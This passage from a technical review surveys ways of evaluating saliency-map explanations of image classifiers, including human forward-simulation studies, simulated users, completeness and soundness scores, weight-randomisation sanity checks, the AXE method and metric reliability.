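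Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their task measures how well a picture communicates an expression, which differs from predicting the AI's output. The same limit applies to a smaller test in *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), whose maps mark named concepts such as "yellow beak". Fifty-eight people chose which of five candidate concepts was highlighted. They were correct 72 per cent of the time with the new method, compared with 58 and 34 per cent for two earlier ones. This is good evidence that people recognised the concepts, but they could recognise a beak equally well if the network had ignored it.

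### Forward simulation

Forward simulation asks for something that only the network can settle, namely its output on a new input. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), ran the largest such experiment on saliency maps described here, with 1,150 participants on Mechanical Turk. Each participant worked through three rounds:

1. Study five images, each with the label the network gave it and, in most groups, a saliency map.
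2. Predict the network's label for seven new images, without maps.

One group saw no maps. A control group saw maps of where people tend to look in an image, which don't depend on the network. The other six groups each saw maps from a different saliency method. After exclusions, every group on every dataset had 30 people.

Several details of this design help prevent misleadingly good results. Participants don't see maps during the test, because a map can reveal the answer, as the selector networks' code for herons and cranes would. They also never learn the correct labels, since their task is to predict the network's output, including its mistakes. Each person sees only one kind of map. In an earlier experiment that Colin and colleagues criticise, the same people saw the images first without explanations and then with them, so practice alone could have produced the improvement.

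The score, called utility, is participants' accuracy with maps divided by the accuracy of the group without them, over all three rounds. A value above 1 means the maps helped.

The images came from three datasets. In the first, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second was a leaf classification task that is hard for untrained people. The third was a subset of ImageNet in which the network had misclassified half the images. Without maps, people correctly predicted the network's output 61.6 per cent of the time on the first, 75.2 on the second and 59.9 on the third.

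| Maps shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM's 1.34 is a large effect, a rise from 61.6 to 82.5 per cent, because a novice can learn most of what there is to know about that classifier from a bright region over snow. No method helped on ImageNet. A patch over an animal's head shows where the network found its evidence but not what that evidence was, and Colin and colleagues found that the difficulty of identifying "what" a map refers to predicted failure better than automatic faithfulness scores did.

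The smaller differences deserve less weight. Thirty people answering 21 questions each give 630 answers per group, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, even if all the answers are independent. Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points on the huskies is far larger than that, but its loss of 6 points on ImageNet is only about twice the standard error, so the evidence that maps do harm is much weaker.

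Colin and colleagues take the results of the group shown control maps as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but that group scored only 3 and 4 points below the group without maps on two datasets, and slightly above it on the leaves. The control does show that an extra picture doesn't improve predictions just by making people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues also name SmoothGrad the most useful method overall, although Grad-CAM clearly beat it on the huskies and trailed it only slightly on the leaves.

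### Decisions made with the model's help

Doctors usually need to decide whether to accept a network's output rather than predict it, because they can already see it. *HIVE* includes a simple version of this problem, in which participants see four possible predictions for an image, each with its own explanation, and try to pick the correct one. They were right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The explanations contained some useful information, but not nearly enough to catch errors reliably.

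Results on easier tasks may not carry over to decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Some participants judged the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI and explanations that gave either examples or general rules. Others did a proxy task, predicting the AI's decision from the explanation. Neither the proxy task results nor people's ratings of trust and preference predicted how well people made the real decisions, even when the ratings came from the people making those decisions.

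The explanations were not saliency maps, so the experiment doesn't measure how large the gap is for maps. But it counts against treating forward simulation as an easier substitute for a decision task, because the two require different skills. Someone may learn to predict exactly when a network will output "malignant" and still not know when that output is wrong.

A decision task can mislead too, because maps can raise accuracy just by persuading people to accept the network's answers. Suppose a network gives the right answer on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without maps, a doctor wrongly overrules it on 20 of those 90 and catches 5 of its 10 errors, for a total of 75 correct decisions. If maps then convince the doctor to accept every answer, the total rises to 90, but the doctor catches no errors. Any convincing-looking picture could have had that effect. Evaluators can detect this problem by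 reporting results separately for cases where the network is wrong, as *HIVE* does for its ratings.

Presentation can also affect decisions. Zhang and colleagues showed ten people without clinical training photographs of skin lesions with various overlays and asked them to judge whether a lesion was a melanoma. One participant thought the lesion varied in colour, a warning sign of melanoma, because the saliency overlay had turned parts of it grey. Participants generally found line drawings more helpful. The study examined their spoken comments, so it suggests what might help people but doesn't measure how often they were right.

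### Can people judge faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot judge faithfulness is the main objection to human studies. It can be set out in three steps:

1. Participants see the photograph, the map and perhaps the label, but not the network's computation.
2. They therefore have to judge the map by something else, such as whether it marks what they would have looked at themselves.
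3. A judgement made on that basis measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

This argument is convincing against ratings. The students who rated gradient maps had more expertise than most users, but their comments were about noise and how well the maps matched the object, and they had nothing better to judge by. The second step is open to question for an expert who knows how a network was trained and so may have good reason to suspect a shortcut.

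Forward simulation avoids the objection because it doesn't ask participants to judge the map. The experimenter compares participants' predictions with the network's outputs, which are the same whether or not anyone approves of the explanation. A participant who thinks snow is a ridiculous reason to call a dog a wolf can still score well by predicting that the network will do so. Experimenters can also check assisted decisions against an independent answer, such as a confirmed diagnosis.

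Identification tasks differ in where the right answer comes from. In the caption experiment it came from a test of the network, but in the heatmap quiz it was the word the experimenters had typed in. A participant in the quiz could therefore identify the word correctly without learning anything true about the model.

### Useful maps and faithful maps

Even when the correct answer doesn't depend on approval, participants' scores don't measure a map's faithfulness. Poor predictions don't show that a map is wrong, because people may be unable to use accurate information. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of a complete list of a network's parameters, which is entirely faithful because it contains everything needed to predict the network's output, but which no human reader could use. A less extreme example is a map that correctly marks a patch of texture too subtle for people to recognise.

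People can predict a network's output well even when the maps they studied are wrong. Suppose a network tells herons from cranes by the shape of the neck alone, and that reeds appear in 90 per cent of the photographs it labels "heron" but only 10 per cent of those it labels "crane". One group of novices studies faithful maps, which mark the neck. They find necks hard to tell apart and predict the network's label correctly 65 per cent of the time. Another group studies unfaithful maps, which mark the reeds wherever there are any. They learn that reeds mean "heron" and, by applying this rule without a mistake, predict the label correctly 90 per cent of the time.

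| New photographs | Maps of the neck | Maps of the reeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ones, half of each species | 65 | 90 |
| Half of each species among reeds | 65 | 50 |

The figures are the percentage of correct predictions. On ordinary photographs, the unfaithful maps lead to far more correct predictions, because people learned from them a pattern in the data that correlates with the network's output. The second row reveals that these maps are unfaithful. Evaluators can therefore make forward simulation a better test of faithfulness by choosing new images on which the possible rules give different answers. But to do that, they must already suspect which rules the network might be following, and people use maps partly to find that out.

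For some purposes the winner in the first row is the better map. Someone who only wants to predict the network's output on everyday photographs gains more from a map that highlights the reeds. A map that outlines a tumour may help a doctor even if the network relied on a hospital tag in the corner of the film. Problems arise when the network is given a photo of a heron on a lawn, or a film from another hospital.

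### What human studies cost

Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one saliency method on one dataset costs $50, having paid each participant $1.40 for five to eight minutes. Anyone with a new method can recruit 30 new people and compare the result with the published ones, which is far cheaper than ROAR's retraining. But every change to a method requires new participants. Trying eight amounts of blur on three datasets would take 720 people and cost $1,200, so developers can't routinely use such a test while adjusting their settings, though they can use a deletion test this way.

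Excluding participants increases the number a study has to recruit. Zhang and colleagues recruited 466 people for their experiment with briefly shown faces, and only 176, or 38 per cent, passed the screening. Those 176 spent a median of 32.8 minutes on the experiment and received £4.00 each, with up to £1.00 more for correct answers. The screening tested ability as well as attention. People had to match expressions to photographs, recognise movements of the facial muscles, and interpret the kinds of picture they were about to see. In the heatmap quiz, the attention check was a single question with an unusually clear map, and 98 per cent of participants passed it.

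A strict check removes careless answers, but if it keeps only people who can already read the pictures, the study measures how well the pictures work for those people. A hospital or a bank would have to give its explanations to the other 62 per cent as well.

Studies with people also need ethics approval, and university review boards approved the experiments on forward simulation, ratings and faces. Experts are harder to recruit than online workers. Jethani and colleagues relied on two radiologists, and the melanoma study used lay people and left testing with experts to future work. Testing on lay people is a serious limitation when the explanation is meant for experts, who have different prior beliefs and may read the same map differently.

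Few of these results have been repeated closely enough to show how stable they are. Evaluators use different tasks, images, instructions and populations, and a method's ranking can change with any of them. Within a single study, Grad-CAM ranked best on the huskies and worst on ImageNet. In the heatmap quiz, 200 people each saw 30 maps from a pool of 1,500, an average of four people per map. That is enough to compare averages between methods but gives little information about any one map.

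Online studies also face the problem that a participant may be a language model. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses a language model to answer surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks. He tested it on surveys, not saliency-map studies, but a model that can interpret images could probably also pass a check that consists of one obvious heatmap. Researchers may have to return to supervised sessions, which are slower and more expensive.

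### Networks in place of participants

Some evaluators replace the participants with machines. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations*, train a student network to imitate a teacher network's outputs on text. Like the human participants in Colin and colleagues' experiment, the student receives explanations during training but not during the test. An explanation is good if it helps the student imitate the teacher better on new inputs. Because this form of forward simulation doesn't require people, an evaluator can easily repeat it many times.

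The student can also learn from thousands of examples, while a person studies fifteen. It can use the exact values of 50,000 pixel scores, and it starts with no preconceptions about what a wolf looks like. An explanation that helps the student may therefore be unreadable to people, and one that helps people by pointing to a familiar object may add nothing to what the student has already learned.

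In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a separate simulated user for each purpose an explanation might serve. Each simulated user received the information a person would see and learned to answer the question that person would face. They tested this on forward simulation, debugging a model and reasoning about how a changed input would affect the output. In each case, they found that the simulated users could identify which explanations would help people.

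Their method works best as a filter. If a well-trained algorithm can't extract the answer from an explanation, people probably can't either, unless they bring relevant knowledge of their own. If the algorithm succeeds, the explanation contains the answer, but the evaluator still has to test whether people can see it. This could save a lot of money by rejecting most candidates before anyone recruits participants.

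Language models come closer to imitating the participant's background knowledge. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a human study comparing counterfactual and causal explanations, with seven language models in place of the people. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but their agreement with people varied with the model and the settings. The study didn't test heat maps, so the result doesn't show that language models read them as people do.

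A broader test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025), gave less encouraging results. It used detailed information about individual people to have language models simulate their answers. Across 19 studies, the correlation between a person's answers and their digital twin's averaged only about 0.2. Evaluators of saliency maps usually need group averages, which are easier to predict than individual answers, and newer models may do better. But a model can predict an average correctly for the wrong reasons. If it was trained on the published studies, for example, it may be reproducing their conclusions instead of responding to the maps.

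The 2026 study of facial expressions by Zhang and colleagues allows a rare direct comparison between a network's scores for visual explanations and people's responses to them. Before recruiting anyone for the timed experiment, the team used CLIP to measure how closely each kind of picture matched the classifier's label. Plain saliency maps ranked last with CLIP, and later with people too. Sketches from CLIPasso, an earlier drawing method, ranked at the top with CLIP, together with the new SketchXplain sketches, but people were significantly worse at recognising the label from CLIPasso's sketches than from SketchXplain's.

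One likely reason is that both drawing methods adjust their strokes to increase a similarity score from CLIP, so using CLIP to score the results favours those methods. Similarly, a deletion test favours maps made with the same generative model that fills its gaps. Zhang and colleagues also tried two other vision models for scoring, but these were insensitive to the facial movements the sketches were meant to convey. For the skin lesions, they dropped the automatic comparison because CLIP's training had not covered medical images, and interviewed people instead.

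## Judging with the network and dataset alone

Gupta and colleagues set out to evaluate saliency maps without participants, annotations or newly trained networks. Their argument starts with a photograph for which a network gave "ship" a probability of at least 0.99 and "cat" a probability of at most 0.00001. They searched for the pixels that would best support "cat", then ran an insertion test that restored those pixels first and left the rest grey. The average probability of "cat" during the test was about 0.18. With a photograph of a bird, the same procedure raised the probability of "frog" from a similarly tiny value to about 0.71.

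The bird photograph contains no frog, but a mask can cut a frog-like shape out of a bird. Gupta and colleagues explain that the positions of the grey pixels give the network information. The same could happen with a map for the correct label. If the probability of "bird" stays high when only the marked pixels remain, the shape of the mask may have supplied part of the evidence, so the test doesn't prove that those pixels caused the original output. These masks work on the original network, whereas the codes hidden in a selector network's choice of pixels need a predictor trained to decode them.

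### Completeness and soundness

In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove any false one. Gupta and colleagues treat a map for a label as a proof that the network assigns that label. Let f be the probability the network gives the label on the full image. Let g be the map's insertion score for that label, with grey filling. Then

completeness = min{max(g, ε₁)/f, 1}

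soundness = min{max(f, ε₂)/g, 1}

Completeness is low if the map fails to reproduce a probability that the network gave, and soundness is low if the map produces a probability that the network did not give. The small thresholds ε₁ and ε₂ keep negligible probabilities from dominating the ratios. For each image, the evaluator takes the worst value over all labels, then averages over images. A saliency method must therefore produce a map for every label, including labels to which the network gave low probability.

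Completeness has a different meaning in attribution theory, where a method's feature scores must add up to the model's output, or to its difference from the output for a reference input (*Feature Attribution from First Principles*, 2025). Integrated gradients met this condition when it assigned the whole rise of 0.993 to a single feature. The completeness that Gupta and colleagues define depends only on how the scores rank the pixels. Additive completeness doesn't guarantee a useful map either. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that methods that are both additively complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

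Gupta and colleagues illustrate their scores with a photograph that a network labelled "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. They compare two maps from their own method, one with a strong and one with a weak penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, with a third from a network that Phang, Park and Geras had trained to produce masks.

| | Strong smoothing | Weak smoothing | Phang and colleagues |
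|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion score, "desk" | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Insertion score, "desktop computer" | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Worst completeness | 0.97 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Worst soundness | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |

An ordinary insertion test covers only "desk" and would rank weak smoothing first. But the weakly smoothed map for "desktop computer" scores 0.29, more than twice the 0.13 probability the network gave that label. Its soundness is therefore 0.13/0.29, or about 0.44 (some ratios differ slightly from those calculated with the table's rounded figures).

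But a score above the network's own probability isn't always an artefact. Suppose a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, and the network gives "elephant" 0.95 and "zebra" 0.04. A good map for "zebra" marks the zebra, and with the elephant hidden, the probability of "zebra" might average 0.60. The soundness is then 0.04/0.60, or about 0.07. The map has correctly located the evidence for "zebra", but its score is low because the elephant no longer competes. Gupta and colleagues present separate elephant and zebra masks as a benefit of their method, and leave open how to extend soundness to images with several labels.

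### Results on Imagenette

Gupta and colleagues make a map by searching for a small mask that keeps the label's probability high when pixels from random training images fill the rest of the image. By default, they optimise a coarse 56 by 56 mask, enlarge it to full size and apply the strong smoothness penalty. The search takes 2,000 steps with 10 random images each, so one map requires 20,000 composites. They tested the method on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Maps for all ten labels require 200,000 composites per photograph, and maps for ImageNet's 1,000 labels would require 20 million. In their ImageNet experiments, they scored only the two most probable labels.

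| Map | Insertion | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default method | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Grey filling instead of random images | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Weaker smoothness penalty | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Full-size mask, without enlargement | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Bright spot at the centre | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
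| Random scores | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Building the maps with random images instead of grey filling raised completeness from 0.64 to 0.84, even though the test itself fills removed pixels with grey. Gupta and colleagues suggest that random images help because they make the search harder, since the kept pixels must outweigh the evidence in another photograph.

Smoothing mainly improves soundness. The weaker penalty lowers soundness from 0.84 to 0.65, and optimising a full-size mask lowers it to 0.58, while completeness barely changes. Gupta and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces completeness only slightly, but the reduction was larger for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where the penalty and mask enlargement together raised soundness from 0.19 to 0.75 and lowered completeness from 0.97 to 0.71.

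Soundness means little without completeness. Random scores reach a soundness of 0.69, higher than two versions of the optimised method, because a random map does little to raise the probability of any label, right or wrong.

The bright spot does not depend on the image or the network, yet it matches the default method on insertion and beats gradient times input on completeness. Gupta and colleagues suspected that it benefits from objects being near the centre, so they repeated the test on crops from the corners of the photographs. The spot's completeness fell to 0.50 and its soundness to 0.54, while the default method scored 0.76 and 0.84. This supports their explanation, but the spot still scored 0.62 on insertion, compared with 0.34 for gradient times input. Part of its success may come from the same bias towards compact masks that Song and colleagues found in ROAR.

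A method can also inflate its soundness by returning the same map for every label. Phang and colleagues' network does this because it makes only one mask per image, and Gupta and colleagues call it "cheating". A map that was not made to support "cat" is unlikely to raise the probability of "cat". When Gupta and colleagues reused one map in their own method, soundness rose considerably and completeness did not fall. Completeness held up because they set ε₁ to 0.01, so any label with a probability below 0.01 has a completeness of 1 whatever its map, and a confident network gives most wrong labels a probability that low. They therefore also report completeness for wrong labels alone, on images where the second label has a probability of at least 0.01. Both methods that reuse one map do badly on that measure.

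### What still comes from outside

The evaluator still has to make choices that neither the network nor the dataset determines, such as the grey filling and the threshold ε₂. Gupta and colleagues set ε₂ to 0.001 for Imagenette and to 0.1 for their tables on CIFAR-10. For the ship photograph, the insertion score for "cat" was 0.18 and the network's probability for "cat" was negligible. The soundness of that map would be 0.006 with a threshold of 0.001 and 0.56 with a threshold of 0.1.

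The smoothness penalty is a further choice, which Gupta and colleagues defend with a theorem about linear classifiers. It states that, after a random shuffle of the features, runs of neighbouring features of a suitable length will very probably support the right label and not the wrong one. For example, suppose five features contribute 3, −1, 2, −1 and 3 to a score, and the label is positive because the total is 6. If any two features can be chosen, the two −1s support a negative label. If the two must be neighbours, the possible sums are 2, 1, 1 and 2, which all support the positive label.

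This is a reason to restrict masks that doesn't depend on how they look to people. But if a network did rely on scattered pixels, the restriction would hide that. Photographs are not shuffled lists, so the theorem doesn't show that smooth masks are safe for images.

The scores also rely on the network responding sensibly to mostly grey images. They are built on the insertion score, and Picard and colleagues found that most of that score accumulates on images far outside the normal range. If a network responds erratically to grey patterns, a thorough search will find a mask for almost any label. The resulting low soundness may reflect the network more than the saliency method.

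If a map scores poorly on completeness, the pixels it marks, shown on a grey background, are not enough to reproduce the network's output. A map can score well on both measures even if the network didn't rely on those pixels in the full image, because other pixels may hold the same evidence.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure whether people can understand a map and don't replace other tests, such as checking that two networks which compute the same function get the same map. They also warn against presenting good scores as proof that a method is safe for high-risk uses.

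### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to detect saliency methods that behave like an edge detector, which can draw a convincing outline of a bird without using a network. The weight test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The label test trains the same architecture on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its maps with those of the properly trained network. Only the weight test is intrinsic, because the label test requires a new network.

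The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially as layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still looked like the bird in the photograph, but the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so on a handwritten digit whose background pixels are zero, they give zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who judges by eye could accept such a map from a network trained on random labels. Gupta and colleagues ran only a weak form of the check, randomising one layer and judging by eye that the maps looked less coherent.

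Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method can fail a sanity check because of the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so good maps of a trained network and a random one might both highlight it. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. It also passed the check when the task was to spot digits with the bottom half missing.

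The evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation is sometimes sensitive to the network. Some doubt about the method remains, because its maps barely changed in Yang and Kim's test, where they should also have differed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that the check may be too easy to pass to help choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the way the weight test measures change. One of its measures, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

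(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, two identical maps give 2/2 = 1, and two maps of independent noise give 0. Pure noise therefore gets an excellent result. The plain gradient is often noisy, so noise may partly explain its success. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces this index with rank correlation and a comparison of local edge directions, but two maps of independent noise also have a rank correlation of about zero. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a variant by Hedström and colleagues that averages over noisy copies of the input to make the results more stable.

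Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only some layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the lake matter, so a good map leaves it dark both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers carry signals past the randomised weights, so the outputs stay correlated with the original ones. This is a strong argument against demanding a complete change when only the top layers are random, but a weaker defence of a method whose maps do not change at all. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a VGG16 network and found that the maps of one method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Some similarity was expected, but a correlation this high suggests the maps hardly depend on the layers that turn features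 into a label.

The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a network's built-in maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals after full randomisation, which looks like a failure. But the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are positive and nearly even. For example, the scores (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) rank two patches in opposite order but have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

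If a map stays the same when every weight is randomised, on a task where the right maps should differ, the method can't be explaining what the network learned. Passing this test confirms much less, and Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because it would produce a completely different map for every network, but its maps would explain nothing about the networks. *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports an overlap of only 0.042 between its masks before and after full randomisation, which is good evidence that the masks are not just edges but doesn't show that they mark the right pixels.

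### Predicting the model from similar cases

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid altered inputs and altered networks. They work with tables, such as medical records, in which each case has a modest number of features. They propose that an evaluation should take account of the individual case and of the model, and that it should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. By these principles they reject fixed annotations, which stay the same when the model changes, and also tests that perturb features. Their alternative, AXE, works as follows:

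1. Take a case and the n features that its explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are closest to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for every case, and score the explanations by the share of correct predictions.

In their illustration, the data form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive. An explanation that ranks the first feature highest scores about 1.0, because cases with a similar first feature get the same output. An explanation that ranks the second feature highest scores about 0.5, because cases with a similar second feature can get either output. A perturbation test gives both explanations zero until the changes are large enough to cross the boundary, and by then many of the altered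 cases are unrealistic.

Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on deliberately misleading explanations. They used models that decided loan and criminal-justice cases by a protected attribute, such as race or sex. An earlier attack had modified these models so that LIME or SHAP would attribute the decisions to a harmless feature instead. In all 10 set-ups, AXE scored explanations that named the protected attribute higher than those that named the harmless feature. A measure that perturbs the top-ranked features failed to do so in 3 of the 10, and one that perturbs the lowest-ranked features failed in 7.

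These are good results, but the test favours AXE because the protected attribute alone determined the output, so the feature the model used was also the best predictor. In other data, the feature the model uses may not be the best predictor, so AXE shares EVAL-X's difficulty with features that occur together, such as herons and reeds. AXE can also miss encoding. If a model always outputs the relevant coin in the three-coin example, an explanation that marks only that coin gets a perfect score with enough neighbours, although it leaves out c.

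AXE uses only the model's outputs on the dataset, so an explanation gets the same score for any two models that agree on every case there, even if they rely on different features. Rawal and colleagues want explanations to depend on the model, but their rule against unrealistic inputs excludes the evidence that would distinguish these two models. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) keeps the same rule, which is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the model's outputs on familiar cases.

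A low AXE score means the top features don't predict the model's output on similar cases, but a high score can't confirm that the model used them. AXE would also be harder to apply to photographs, because two pictures of the same heron, shifted by a few pixels, can differ at nearly every marked pixel. The nearest neighbours might then share a patch of sky rather than a bird.

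## Whether the standards agree

Which saliency method performs best often depends on the standard used. Integrated gradients, for example, did worse than random removal in the ROAR experiments of Hooker and colleagues but came first on the reversed test of Cai and colleagues. Such conflicts may arise because at least one of the standards is faulty, or because they measure different things, in which case both results could be right.

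In the earlier example, the network tells herons from cranes by the neck alone, but novices predicted its output best after studying maps of the reeds. If an annotator had outlined the whole bird, a different map would score best under each of the four standards, even if every measurement were flawless.

| What the standard measures | Best map |
|---|---|
| What the network uses | The neck |
| Where the data hold information about the label | The bird and the reeds |
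| Fit with human marks | The whole bird |
| Help to novices who have to predict the output | The reeds |

A conflict between two rows of this table is therefore not evidence of a fault. A conflict within a row is some evidence, but it is not conclusive, because removing the head and showing only the head are both reasonable tests of what the network uses. The clearest sign of a fault is a ranking that changes with a detail that should not matter, such as the colour that replaces removed pixels.

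### How to test a standard

*Validity* is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and *reliability* is how consistent its results are. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies both concepts to saliency metrics. Nobody can check a metric's validity directly without the correct maps, but an unreliable metric can't be valid. An evaluator can check whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on different images, and whether its ranking matches that of another standard. The evaluator can also damage a map and see whether its score falls, as Zheng and colleagues did by adding noise.

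To compare two rankings, evaluators usually compute Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and there are n methods without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. Here are invented scores for four methods. Lower scores are better on the deletion test, and higher scores are better in the pointing game.

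| Method | Deletion score | Rank | Pointing game, % | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.12 | 1 | 48 | 4 | 9 |
| Q | 0.15 | 2 | 81 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0.19 | 3 | 74 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 0.22 | 4 | 60 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. The method that wins the deletion test comes last in the pointing game, but both standards put Q, R and S in the same order, which the correlation alone doesn't show. A correlation across only four methods is also weak evidence, because two random orders of four have a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

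### From one image to the next

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their checks from psychological testing. In their analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each saliency method is a test, and each image is an examiner. They measured three kinds of consistency:

- **Inter-rater reliability** is high if a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.
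- **Inter-method reliability** is high if the images that score well with one saliency method also score well with the others.
- **Internal consistency** is high if different metrics give similar scores to the same method's maps.

They applied four saliency methods and an edge detector to all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using one network with 86 per cent accuracy. Two of their metrics were deletion tests that removed up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels, one starting with the highest-scoring pixels and the other with the lowest. Another metric, called faithfulness, altered one pixel at a time and correlated the drop in the output with the pixel's score.

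The highest alpha was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, which the test ranked low fairly consistently, alpha fell to 0.37. An average ranking therefore poorly predicts which method will give the best map of a new photograph. The metric isn't necessarily faulty, though, because the best method may really differ between images.

Other results do point to a fault. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, SHAP overtook gradient times input as the best method in the highest-first test. Removing the lowest-scoring pixels first changed the ranking even more, putting the edge detector among the best methods and gradient times input last. The edge detector gives low scores to flat areas such as sky, and painting those in an average colour removes little information, whichever parts of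 the image the network uses.

Internal consistency was also poor. The correlation between faithfulness and the highest-first test ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the size of the gradient. The two orders of deletion correlated at 0.11 to 0.77, but these higher correlations may indicate worse consistency, because a high score is good in one order and bad in the other. If these are raw scores, as the formula suggests, a positive correlation means that a method tends to do well in one test on the same images where it does badly in the other. This would happen if the network's confidence collapses easily on some images, whichever pixels are deleted. The same effect could inflate inter-method reliability, which reached 0.67, because such images would get similar scores with every saliency method.

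Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an example of how metrics can be unreliable, not as a general law. Better ways of filling in deleted pixels can fix part of the problem, since the two deletion orders agreed much better on the same dataset after Rong and colleagues switched to noisy linear imputation.

### Disturbing the image or the network

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that if nobody can verify a map, nobody can verify a score computed from it either. However, an evaluator can verify whether a disturbance to the image or the network changed the prediction. Their tool, MetaQuantus, uses this to test metrics:

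1. Score the maps of several saliency methods on undisturbed images.
2. Add noise to the image or the weights, too weak to change the predicted class, and make and score new maps. The scores and the ranking of the methods should stay nearly the same.
3. Repeat with noise strong enough to change the predicted class. The scores should now differ clearly and be worse.
4. Combine the results into one number between 0 and 1, where 1 is best.

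On ImageNet, pixel flipping (a deletion test) and the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues both scored 0.70. The pointing game scored 0.54, and faithfulness correlation, which compares a map's scores with changes in the output, scored 0.48.

No metric came close to 1, partly because of how the score is calculated. One of its four components is the average p-value of a statistical test for whether weak noise shifted the metric's scores. If the noise only moves scores up and down at random, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so a metric that was perfect on the other three components would score 0.875 overall. For ImageNet, 16 of the 20 average p-values lay between 0.39 and 0.59.

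The strong noise has a different problem. Hedström and colleagues disturb the weights, then compute a new map from the disturbed network. A gradient map is still the correct gradient of that network, so its score on a perfect measure of faithfulness wouldn't have to fall. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by damaging only the map.

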